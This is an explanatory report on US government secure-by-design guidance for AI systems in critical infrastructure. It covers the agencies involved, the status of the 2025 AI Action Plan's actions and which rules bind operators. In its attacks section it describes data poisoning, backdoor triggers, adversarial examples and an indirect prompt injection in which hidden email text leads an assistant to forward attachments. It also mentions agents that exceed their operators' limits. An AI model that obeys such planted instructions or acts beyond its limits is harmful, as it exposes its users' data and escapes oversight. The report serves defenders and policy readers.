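# Secure-by-design guidance for AI systems in US government and critical infrastructure

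## The threats, the agencies and the documents

Secure-by-design guidance for AI is the advice that US agencies publish on how to build, buy and run AI systems that withstand attack. It covers a model's training data, the model itself, the computers it runs on, and the accounts and equipment it can reach once deployed. Most of it comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Defense, often together with the cyber agencies of allied countries. The agencies write for federal offices, defense contractors and the operators of critical infrastructure, which means sectors such as power, water and health care whose failure would harm the country. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for secure-by-design AI in all safety-critical and homeland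 security uses.

### Secure by design

Secure by design means building security into a product from the start, with the maker carrying the burden instead of the customer. CISA took up the idea in April 2023, in a paper published with the NSA, the FBI and several allied agencies. The agencies objected that makers of ordinary software shipped products with well-known kinds of flaws and left customers to install patches, change default passwords and watch for intruders. A small water utility cannot rewrite the code it has bought and may have no security staff, but the maker can remove a flaw once for every customer. CISA had no power to order changes, so it urged makers to drop default passwords, include security logs at no extra charge, and write new code in programming languages that rule out whole classes of memory error.

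CISA soon extended the argument to AI. On its *Artificial Intelligence* topic page, the agency compares AI's security problems with those of earlier generations of software whose makers left security to the customer. It grants that AI may differ from other software but holds that fundamental security practices still apply.

An AI system includes servers, passwords and software libraries, so an intruder who steals an administrator's password can attack it without knowing anything about machine learning. The model also has weaknesses that remain even when the servers are well run.

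### Why AI needs more than ordinary software security

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a spam filter blocks every message that contains a certain phrase, an engineer who wants to know why it blocked an invoice can find the line of code responsible. A machine learning model has no such line, because its rules come from examples that engineers collect, such as a million messages each labeled "spam" or "not spam". A training program adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, until its total error over all the examples is as low as the program can get it. Because every example contributes to that total, someone who can add, remove or relabel examples can shift the point at which the error is lowest, and so change the model's rules without touching the code.

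Code review won't catch bad training examples, and patching the code won't fix their effects, because the fault isn't in the code. Engineers have to find the bad examples and retrain the model, or try to correct it with further training and then check that the correction held.

A learned rule also has unintended gaps. The model may do well on its training examples and later tests, but the possible inputs vastly outnumber both, and an attacker can search among them for ones the model gets wrong. Large language models have the further weakness that they receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, with no fully reliable way to separate the two.

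How far a maker can fix these problems is uncertain. Cryptographers can prove that certain schemes are secure under stated conditions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) points out that no such proof exists for the machine learning algorithms in wide use. Researchers have also begun to prove limits on what common defenses can achieve. Engineers adopt most defenses because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. This makes secure by design difficult to apply to AI, because a software maker can eliminate a class of memory errors by changing programming language, but the maker of a model can usually only lower the risk.

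### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) is NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI. Its authors came from NIST, the American and British governments' AI institutes, Northeastern University and the network company Cisco. They wrote it partly to agree on a shared vocabulary, since security staff and machine learning researchers had been using different words for the same things. The catalogue separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

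Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on each kind of system by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, can do and knows. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong answers (a violation of *integrity*) or get secrets out of it. With generative systems, an attacker may also want to misuse the model by getting round the limits its maker has placed on it. What the attacker can do is the most useful category for a defender in practice, because it gives a list of things to guard: the training data, the model itself, its inputs in use, the source code and the right to send it queries. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the system, while a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers it gives. Testers study the white-box case because it is the worst one, but black-box attacks are more practical because they need only the interface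 that ordinary users have.

*Data poisoning* is planting false or malicious examples in the data from which a model learns. For example, a spammer might send a company thousands of junk messages stuffed with words from its everyday business mail. When the company's filter retrains on them, it learns to treat those words as signs of junk and starts to block real invoices. The spammer doesn't have to falsify any labels, because the messages really are junk. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning "clean-label" when the attacker does not control the labels. Checking the labels will not expose it. Researchers had already shown poisoning attacks on software that detects computer worms in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. An attacker with access to the model can instead alter its weights directly, which is called *model poisoning*. The term also covers malicious code that a supplier slips into a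 model before delivery.

A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, a malware scanner with a backdoor might catch every malicious file its owner tests it on but let through any file that contains one odd string of characters. To plant and use a backdoor through data, an attacker has to put the trigger into the training examples and later into the malicious file. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both the training data and the model's input. An attacker who controls the source code can plant a backdoor without controlling the training data, particularly where the owner has paid another company to do the training. Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor defense because the test files are unlikely to contain the trigger.

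An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. In the best-known case, small changes to the surface of a stop sign cause a vision model to classify it as a speed limit sign. Researchers have also used altered glasses to make face recognition misidentify the wearer. The catalogue's name for this attack is *evasion*. The attack does not change the model, so a model can be vulnerable even when an operator has confirmed that every weight matches the version the agency approved.

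In *prompt injection*, a language model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. For example, a federal office might use an assistant to summarize incoming email, and one message might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest attachments to an outside address. If the assistant can send mail, it may do so. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection to distinguish it from cases in which the user types the hostile instructions. They list it under three attacker goals (loss of availability, wrong behavior and loss of privacy), which reflects how much the damage depends on what the model can reach. The potential damage is greatest with an AI agent, a model connected to tools or accounts so that it can take actions as well as give answers.

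Attackers can also use a model's answers to extract private data from its training set. An insurer, for instance, might query a model that a clinic trained on its HIV patients' records and judge from the model's confidence whether a certain person's record was among them. An attacker may also be able to extract passages of training text word for word from a generative model. Encrypting the data during training does not rule out such leaks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a model's answers may reveal data that its makers kept confidential throughout training.

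Theft of weights, the last of the main threats, can happen in two ways. An intruder may break into a server and copy the file. A rival may instead send many questions to a paid service and use the answers to work out how the model behaves or to train an imitation. The NIST catalogue covers the second route, as *model extraction*, but not break-ins, which are covered in the older literature on computer security. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the owner's restrictions and study it for white-box attacks on every other copy in use, so a theft from one organization can put others in danger.

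By July 2024, the authors had counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject published since 2021. They also report that people have demonstrated such attacks under real-world conditions, with growing sophistication. These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but it is harder to establish how often criminals or foreign states use them.

### The agencies and their changing names

In September 2025 President Trump signed an order giving the Department of Defense a second title, the Department of War. The order did not change the department's name in statute, which only Congress can do, so both names are in use.

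The second change is to the term for AI itself. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the new term incorporates the existing legal definition of AI, and that earlier regulations, contracts and technical documents keep their wording unless amended. The scope of the law is therefore unchanged. The firm sees a risk that federal terminology will diverge from the terms used in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs.

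The term "superintelligence" is easy to misunderstand in federal documents from late 2026, where it can refer to something as simple as a spam filter. Elsewhere it usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies were still writing "AI", so anyone searching for current guidance has to try both terms.

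The White House's June 2026 fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* accompanied an order to prioritize the cyber defense of national security systems, the Department of War's information systems, and those of the civilian government. Roughly speaking, the NSA looks after the first group, the department's Chief Information Officer the second, and CISA the third.

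CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It helps defend civilian agencies and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, most of which is privately owned. On AI, it writes guidance, assesses threats to infrastructure and brings companies together with government. In June 2024 it ran the first federal tabletop exercise with private companies on responding to an AI security incident.

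The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects national security systems, which handle classified material or support military and intelligence work. It opened an AI Security Center in 2023. The center published the May 2025 joint guidance on protecting AI data, which the NSA (2025) addressed especially to system owners and administrators in the Defense Department, national security systems and the defense industry. By October 2026 the center had become the Super Intelligence Security Center.

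NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, does research and testing and writes standards and guidelines, but has no enforcement role. Its web page on the subject dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. In August, NIST (2026) announced that it will carry out two projects through its Centers for AI in Manufacturing and Critical Infrastructure for the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI.

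An AI center within NIST has had three names in about three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is the government's main point of contact for companies that want their commercial models tested or want to do joint research on securing them. Its work also covers more than protecting AI systems. For example, NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on the center's draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using a model.

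Two offices at the Defense Department matter here. The Chief Information Officer sets the department's cybersecurity rules, including the process for authorizing systems to operate, and in July 2025 issued a guide to applying that process to AI. The Chief Digital and AI Office provides AI to the forces. It became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office supports the War Data Platform and the Maven Smart System, which brings military data together for commanders. The department said that existing programs and solicitations would continue under the new name. But Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts were urging the Pentagon to publish more about the office, as it had done under the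 old name.

### The documents

The first major document to apply secure by design to AI was *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 with the backing of agencies from 18 countries. It is for "providers" of AI systems, which includes both companies that train a model from scratch and companies that build a product on someone else's model.

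The guidelines cover four stages of a system's life. At the design stage, providers should work out who might attack the system and how, and consider security when choosing a model, because a larger or more complex one may be harder to defend. During development, they should check their suppliers and track and document their data and models. Before release, they should protect the weights and servers, prepare for incidents and test the system's security. Once the system is running, they should monitor its inputs and behavior, and treat every update as carefully as a new version, since changes to the data or model can affect how the system behaves.

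The guidelines place the burden on the provider because users, including companies that build another firm's model into their own product, seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what they are accepting and how to use the system safely. The document is short and general, and it has no numbered controls that an auditor could check a system against. Later documents add detail to parts of it.

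| Date | Document | Issuer | Audience | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, with partners | Providers of AI systems | Security from design to operation |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA's AI center, with CISA, the FBI and allies | Organizations running AI that others built | Safe installation and operation |
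| April 2024 | *Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* | Homeland Security | Infrastructure operators | Managing risks from AI |
| November 2024 | *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for AI in Critical Infrastructure* | Homeland Security | Cloud firms, AI developers, operators, government and civil society | Who should do what |
| March 2025 | *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) | Vassilev and colleagues, for NIST | People who build, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Attacks, defenses and vocabulary |
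| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA, with CISA, the FBI and allies | System owners and administrators, especially in defense | Protecting training and operating data |
| July 2025 | *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* | Defense Department's Chief Information Officer | The department's system owners and security officials | Fitting its security process to AI |
| July 2025 | *America's AI Action Plan* | White House | Federal agencies | National AI policy |
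| December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology* | CISA and Australia's cyber agency, with partners | Operators of industrial equipment | AI in systems that control machinery |
| October 2026 | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* | NIST, NSA and CISA | Organizations training or testing highly capable agents | Agents that exceed their instructions |

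Five of these ten documents are mainly for organizations that own or run AI systems: the two from April 2024, the data guidance, the Defense Department's guide and the principles for operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. They focus on operators with good reason, since an operator often supplies some of the data and decides which accounts and machines a model can access, and the model's maker cannot make those choices for it. But this focus also leaves customers with much of the work that secure by design was supposed to spare them. For example, a water utility that buys a commercial model cannot inspect the data used to train it, however carefully the utility follows the guidance.

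The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA again addresses the makers of AI systems, and covers a danger missing from the earlier list of attacks. It defines "control incidents" as cases in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits without being told to by the operator or an attacker. The definition excludes misbehavior caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, since the agencies count those actions as instructed by an attacker.

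## What the 2025 AI Action Plan asked for and what has been done

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, calls for secure-by-design AI in safety-critical and homeland security uses in a single sentence. The sentence appears in three adjoining passages on security, which together run a page and a half and recommend eight actions for federal agencies. By December 2026, there was no public result from two of the most clearly defined actions, a center for sharing information about AI threats and an intelligence community standard on AI assurance. The Treasury was by then running a program that President Trump had ordered in June 2026 and that did some of the work the center might have done.

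### Three passages on security

In the first passage, on critical infrastructure, the White House expected AI to help both attackers and defenders. It urged infrastructure owners, many of them short of money, to adopt AI tools for cyber defense, but warned that these tools can themselves be attacked. For example, intruders could fool a model that a utility installs to detect them on its network. The sentence on secure-by-design AI follows from that warning.

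The second passage has "secure-by-design" in its title but uses the idea differently from CISA, which places responsibility for security on the maker. The White House gave the government, as a customer, a responsibility to protect the AI systems it relies on, especially in national security, from "spurious or malicious inputs". None of the eight actions requires anything of companies that sell models.

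The third passage is about incident response, on the assumption that some systems will fail anyway. The White House wanted agencies and companies to cover AI failures in their existing response plans, so that a failure does little harm to essential services.

These passages list data poisoning, adversarial examples and privacy attacks as examples of the danger. They do not list prompt injection or AI agents, although the guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 was entirely about agents.

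### What an operator would have to show

The plan's central recommendation is that AI in these uses should be secure by design, robust, resilient and "instrumented to detect performance shifts". It should also raise an alert at signs of malicious activity, such as poisoning or adversarial examples. The plan uses "should" rather than "must". The White House defined none of the terms, so operators who want to comply have to work out what each one means in practice.

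It is unclear which AI systems are in scope. A model that sets the chlorine dose for a town's drinking water is safety-critical, and one that drafts the water bills is not. A model that only advises the person who sets the dose is harder to classify, because the utility could argue that a human makes the decision. But if a tired technician accepts every suggestion, the model has nearly as much control over the dose as if it ran the pump, so it probably belongs in scope.

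An operator needs evidence mostly from a system's maker to show that the system is *secure by design*. The operator can ask which attacks the maker considered, where the training data came from and what tests the maker ran before release, and can write these requests into a contract. Because the operator usually cannot check the answers, it may be able to prove only that it requested the information.

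Eleven months later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains Trump's instructions on AI in defense and intelligence, officially defined *robust* as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the conditions the system was intended for. An operator who uses this definition still has to choose the level and list the circumstances. For cameras that watch a substation fence, the standard might be to detect 95% of intruders by day, at night, in snow and with one camera out of service. But the definition does not distinguish bad weather from an adversary. A system could pass these tests and still miss a man wearing a jacket with a pattern designed to defeat it, so the operator would also need tests with deliberately altered inputs.

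The White House did not define *resilient* in either document. Engineers usually use the word to mean that a service keeps running, or recovers quickly, after something breaks. Good evidence of this would be a drill in which staff switch off the model, run the pumps by hand and restore the approved copy within a stated time. This is probably the easiest part for a small operator because it requires no knowledge of how the model works.

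*Instrumented to detect performance shifts* takes more work. The operator needs a baseline, a measurement that staff repeat, and a threshold at which somebody acts. The measurement is difficult because the operator has to know the right answers. Suppose an airport's scanning model misses 5% of prohibited items. Nobody knows which real bags contained the items it missed, so each month staff send through 100 test bags with prohibited items inside. They should see about five misses. If they set the alarm to sound at ten misses, chance alone will trigger it in about 3% of months. If the true miss rate then doubles to 10%, the alarm will sound in only about 55% of months, though staff have roughly a 91% chance of catching the change within three months. More test bags would catch it sooner but cost more. Calling a system "instrumented" therefore means little without saying how large a shift the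 operator can detect and how fast, and the plan sets no figure for either.

The last requirement, an *alert to malicious activity*, is the hardest to meet. Staff cannot tell from a rising miss rate alone whether travelers have started to pack a new kind of battery, which is data drift, or somebody poisoned the data in the last retraining. Some attacks hardly change the average miss rate. A scanner with a backdoor misses only the bags that carry the trigger, so it still does well on test bags without the trigger. If the poisoning happened before staff took their first measurement, the baseline already includes its effects.

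An operator therefore needs separate checks on the training data and on individual inputs. It can test those checks against known attacks, but because machine learning lacks security proofs, it cannot show that they would catch new attacks. It can report only which attacks it tried and the share the checks detected.

No agency has the job of setting these thresholds or judging an operator's evidence. Six of the eight actions are about sharing information or responding to incidents. The other two, for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, are about how to build AI systems or gain confidence in them.

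### The eight actions

The White House named a lead for six of the actions. "Unverified" in the table means that we did not search for the finished work, so the agency may have completed it.

| Action | Lead | What would count as done | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) | Homeland Security, with NIST's AI center and the National Cyber Director's office | A working center that circulates threat reports across sectors | Draft memo under review in February 2026; web and news searches show no launch since |
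| Issue and maintain guidance for companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | Homeland Security | Published advice on fixing and responding to them, with regular updates | Unverified |
| Share known AI vulnerabilities with industry | None named | A single route by which agencies tell companies about flaws in AI systems | Treasury opened a related channel in July 2026, mainly for flaws in ordinary software |
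| Refine the Responsible AI and Generative AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits | Defense Department, with NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | No clear end point; new editions would be evidence | Unverified |
| Publish an intelligence community standard on AI assurance | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with the Defense Department and NIST's AI center | A standard issued under Directive 505 | None on a public list from July 2026; two web searches found none |
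| Include AI in incident response standards and the capabilities of response teams | NIST, including its AI center | Standards, practices and equipment that cover AI failures and attacks | Unverified as a whole; October 2026 guidance covers one part |
| Revise CISA's response playbooks | None named, but the playbooks are CISA's | New playbooks that cover AI, and matching changes at each agency | Unverified |
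| Encourage sharing of AI vulnerability information under Executive Order 14306 | Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | AI flaws handled in the agencies' normal processes, with evidence of sharing | Unverified |

### The AI-ISAC

Companies in one sector use an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, to warn each other of attacks and exchange reports with the government. If criminals get past one hospital's login system, the health sector's ISAC can describe their methods to other hospitals before the criminals reach them. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, as the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive pointed out. A bank and a hospital may use the same model, so a flaw that one finds matters to the other.

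On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that agencies were still exchanging a draft memo on setting up the center. He gave no timeline. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Andersen said the administration was considering several options and wanted a design good enough that industry would not later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that talks with industry were continuing.

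Some in industry think the AI-ISAC would itself duplicate the information-sharing centers that already exist. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology sector's center (IT-ISAC), welcomed the White House's interest in sharing but favored using the existing centers. IT-ISAC has a stake in the answer, but its position makes sense for a threat such as phishing written with AI, since the messages reach a bank the same way as any other phishing. It is less convincing for a backdoor in a widely used model, because the model's maker would have to reach customers in every sector at once.

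Either way, companies have to be willing to talk. A company that describes an incident to the government or its competitors may be giving evidence to a regulator or a plaintiff. Homeland Security has created a council called ANCHOR-CI to replace its old forum for discussions with infrastructure companies. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that the new charter leaves out the old forum's liability protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that the government must deal with the legal risks that stop companies from sharing information.

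A second protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was close to expiring in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026). The act shields companies that share threat information under its terms. A model maker that discovers its product is leaking customers' data would have particular reason to want legal protection before telling anyone.

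CISA, the agency best placed to build the center, has also grown weaker. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described it as short of resources, and Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously* that it was absent from the White House's new AI task force.

### Two meanings of "AI vulnerability"

Two of the eight actions concern sharing information about AI vulnerabilities. An "AI vulnerability" can be a flaw in an AI system, such as a backdoor, or a flaw in ordinary software that somebody found with AI. The plan seems to refer to the first kind, but the government's most visible effort since then addresses the second.

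That effort comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm reported ones, and decide which patches should go out first. The White House announced the launch in mid-July, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

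The clearinghouse is called Gold Eagle. In CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, officials said it was already receiving reports and would use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped develop the platform that takes in outside reports.

Gold Eagle could partly protect AI systems. If a scan finds a memory error in a software library that runs models, the clearinghouse can help get the patch to everyone who uses the library. But if the model itself has a backdoor, somebody has to find every copy in use, tell the owners to withdraw it, and retrain or replace it. The executive order contains no procedure for this.

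The Treasury could go further. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the clearinghouse more broadly, as a central place for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats.

A process for reporting flaws in AI systems existed before the plan. On January 14, 2025, six days before President Biden left office, CISA (2025) released a playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its forum for working with companies. The playbook describes a voluntary process for sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems, and what CISA will do with the reports. The White House told agencies to build on existing mechanisms, so this process, if well used, might achieve much of the plan's goals.

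The eighth action concerns how the government itself handles such flaws. Executive Order 14306, which Trump signed on June 6, 2025, amended a cybersecurity order that Biden had signed in January. It gave the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until November 1, 2025 to add AI software vulnerabilities to their existing processes for tracking, reporting and fixing flaws. They also had to share technical signs that an attacker had compromised an AI system.

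In the Action Plan, the White House asked the same three to "encourage the responsible sharing" of information as part of this work. The order already required most of this, so this action, unlike the other seven, had a deadline from the start.

### The intelligence community standard

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, makes policy through numbered directives and can issue standards that spell out the details. The White House wanted a standard under Directive 505 on AI assurance, which roughly means evidence that a system works as intended and withstands attack.

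ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was already close to what the plan's central sentence asks for. It dates from January 17, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and requires intelligence agencies to keep testing their AI for "unexpected performance shifts", either continuously or at intervals that each agency chooses. Agencies must also track each model's origin and history and list it in a central registry. The directive does not say how large a shift should cause concern, a detail that a standard could supply.

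The fifth action overlaps with a duty that Congress had already written into law. A provision of the U.S. Code gave the Director of National Intelligence until December 22, 2024 to set minimum guidelines for continuously monitoring models and for deciding when poor performance means an agency should retrain or retire one. The guidelines must also specify when agencies have to test a model against techniques meant to undermine its availability, integrity or privacy.

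No such standard has appeared in public. A July 22, 2026 copy of the Federation of American Scientists' list of intelligence directives and standards shows nothing issued under Directive 505, and two web searches found nothing. ODNI may have issued a standard since July or kept one classified, though the White House asked it to "publish" one.

Directive 505 tells agencies to follow the minimum risk practices in National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden issued in October 2024. Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026. It is unclear whether "associated guidance" includes Directive 505, but at the least its risk rules now refer to a rescinded document.

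NSPM-11 may also have made a separate intelligence standard less necessary. It gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance. The accompanying guidance has to set baseline security practices for the whole "national security enterprise", which includes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others with a national security role. Officials had the same deadline for standard methods of testing national security AI. The White House reviews both before any publication, so defense and intelligence officials could have met the deadline without anyone outside government knowing.

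Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) read the memorandum as a shift from governance first to adoption first. The timetable partly supports this reading. Defense and intelligence agencies had the same 120 days to change their purchasing so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. An agency could therefore have been ready to buy a new model on the day the baseline for securing it was sent for review.

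### Guidance, toolkits and playbooks

The other four actions mostly add to existing work. Homeland Security's guidance for companies would be the most useful of these to a small operator if it explained how to handle a flaw in a model the operator cannot retrain. Sensible advice might be to cut the model's access to equipment, return to manual operation and demand a corrected version from the maker. CISA's December 2025 principles for operational technology would only partly count as this guidance, because they cover adding AI to industrial equipment, not AI vulnerabilities in general.

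The plan asks the Defense Department to "continue to refine" its frameworks and toolkits. Almost any new edition would satisfy that wording, so a revision would not show whether the department's AI had become more secure.

NIST's task includes standards, best practices and the "fly-away kits" that response teams carry to a victim's site. The October 2026 guidance on control incidents provides some of this. But the White House was worried mainly about attacks, which the guidance excludes from its definition. The guidance therefore addresses a gap that the plan did not mention, and much of the work on attacks remains to be done.

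Of the eight, the playbook revision comes closest to creating a new duty. It would require agencies' chief information security officers to consult their AI and privacy officials, and NIST's AI center, when responding to an incident.

### Whether the 2026 orders took over

Neither Executive Order 14409 nor NSPM-11 cancels any of the eight actions or mentions the Action Plan. The order doesn't mention the AI-ISAC either. But in practice, the Treasury now leads the government's main exchange with companies about newly found software flaws, and the joint assurance strategy may serve the same purpose as the intelligence standard.

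The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the September 2026 order on "super intelligence" as a change of term, and the order does not appear to reassign any of the eight tasks. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. A new definition could eventually change which systems federal AI policies cover.

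The White House task force may matter more. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' account of a Reuters report. An AI-ISAC could have collected the same reports, so the administration would have to decide what purpose the center would still serve.

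### How far the plan changed anything

When the plan came out, the trade outlet CyberScoop said that it built on earlier efforts to promote secure by design in AI. Biden's officials had already told intelligence agencies to test for performance shifts and given companies a process for reporting AI vulnerabilities. The two administrations asked for much the same things on the security of AI systems, even though the plan's rhetoric about the previous administration is hostile and Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2026 that some tasks in Executive Order 14409 also resemble tasks in the revoked Biden order.

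The case against the plan is that none of it is mandatory. The White House described it as policy recommendations for "near-term execution", but set no deadline or budget for any of the eight actions. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the plan in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. A power company could ignore the plan's central sentence without breaking any rule.

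Deadlines seem to have helped. The Congressional Research Service listed nine tasks in Executive Order 14409, eight of them with due dates. The White House announced the clearinghouse about two weeks after the deadline for forming it, while the AI-ISAC had not publicly launched more than sixteen months after the plan. Funding does not explain the difference, because the order relies on existing appropriations and the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funds for 2027. Urgency may explain some of it. By summer 2026, officials were worried about models that could find software flaws at scale, and a program to patch those flaws was easier to justify quickly than a center for sharing reports of poisoned data.

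## Working out which rules bind a system and who checks

Whether the owner of an AI system has to follow a given document depends mostly on who runs the system and for whom. A power company, for example, can ignore the Action Plan but must follow the federal reliability standards for its control room, even if the software there is a machine learning model.

The rules come as law, contract or advice. Law here includes statutes, regulations and White House orders to federal agencies. Contracts bind companies that sell to the government. The rest is advice, including the joint guidance from CISA, the NSA and their partners on protecting data and deploying models. The same agency can issue both requirements and advice. NIST wrote the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must apply (SP 800-53) and a catalogue of attacks on AI (AI 100-2), which is voluntary.

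### Four questions

An owner can usually find the binding rules by asking:

1. Does the system handle classified material or directly support military or intelligence work? If so, it is probably a national security system. Defense and intelligence officials set its rules, and the White House budget office's AI memoranda do not apply.
2. Does a federal agency run it, or a company on an agency's behalf? Federal information security law applies.
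3. Does a company sell it to the government, or use government data to build it? The company has to read its contract.
4. Does it help to run a regulated service, such as electricity or water? The sector may have its own rules.

More than one set of rules can apply to a system. A company that hosts a model for the Army, for example, may have duties under both its contract and federal information security law.

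| Who runs the system | Law or binding order | Contract | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department or intelligence agency | Information security law, applied through their own rules; the fiscal 2026 defense act; NSPM-11 | Terms they set for suppliers | The Defense Department's AI tailoring guide; joint guidance |
| Civilian agency | Information security law; NIST's security controls; CISA's directives; budget office memoranda | Terms it sets for suppliers, some of them compulsory | NIST's AI 100-2; joint guidance |
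| Contractor | Information security law, if it runs a system for an agency; penalties for false claims | Security clauses, including NIST SP 800-171 for many defense contractors | Joint guidance, unless the contract includes it |
| Private infrastructure operator | Sector rules, where they exist | Its own agreements with suppliers | Nearly all federal guidance on AI security |

The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide* says system owners "should" use it to choose safeguards for AI, which makes it a recommendation rather than a requirement. Owners still have to get their systems authorized, so an owner who ignores the guide will probably have to explain why.

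### Federal agencies

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information and systems, including systems that contractors run for it. Civilian agencies do this mainly by applying NIST's security controls. The act doesn't mention machine learning, but a model on an agency's server is part of an information system, so controls on passwords, logs and software changes cover it. CISA can issue directives that civilian agencies must follow, but it can't issue them for the Defense Department's systems or national security systems.

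The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adds AI-specific rules in two memoranda released in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it (White House, 2025). Agencies must apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI, which OMB defines by its potential for "significant impacts when deployed" (quoted in MeriTalk). The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. Agencies that buy AI must bar the vendor from training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without consent. OMB reviews every agency's budget, which gives officials a strong reason to comply, but the public generally can't sue to enforce a memorandum.

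OMB can also withdraw rules as easily as it makes them. Under President Biden, it required software makers to attest that they followed secure development practices before agencies could use their products. Memorandum M-26-05, which the White House dates to January 23, 2026, ended that requirement and let each agency decide what assurance to demand. The attestation was probably the closest the government had come to making secure by design a condition of sale.

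### The defense authorization acts

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, set AI security requirements for the Defense Department. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to put a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity into effect. The policy must cover prompt injection, model extraction, tampering and "model serialization attacks", in which an attacker hides malicious code in the file that stores a model. By August 31, the Secretary also had to give the two Armed Services committees a review of the department's current practices, including the risks from AI that staff use without authorization.

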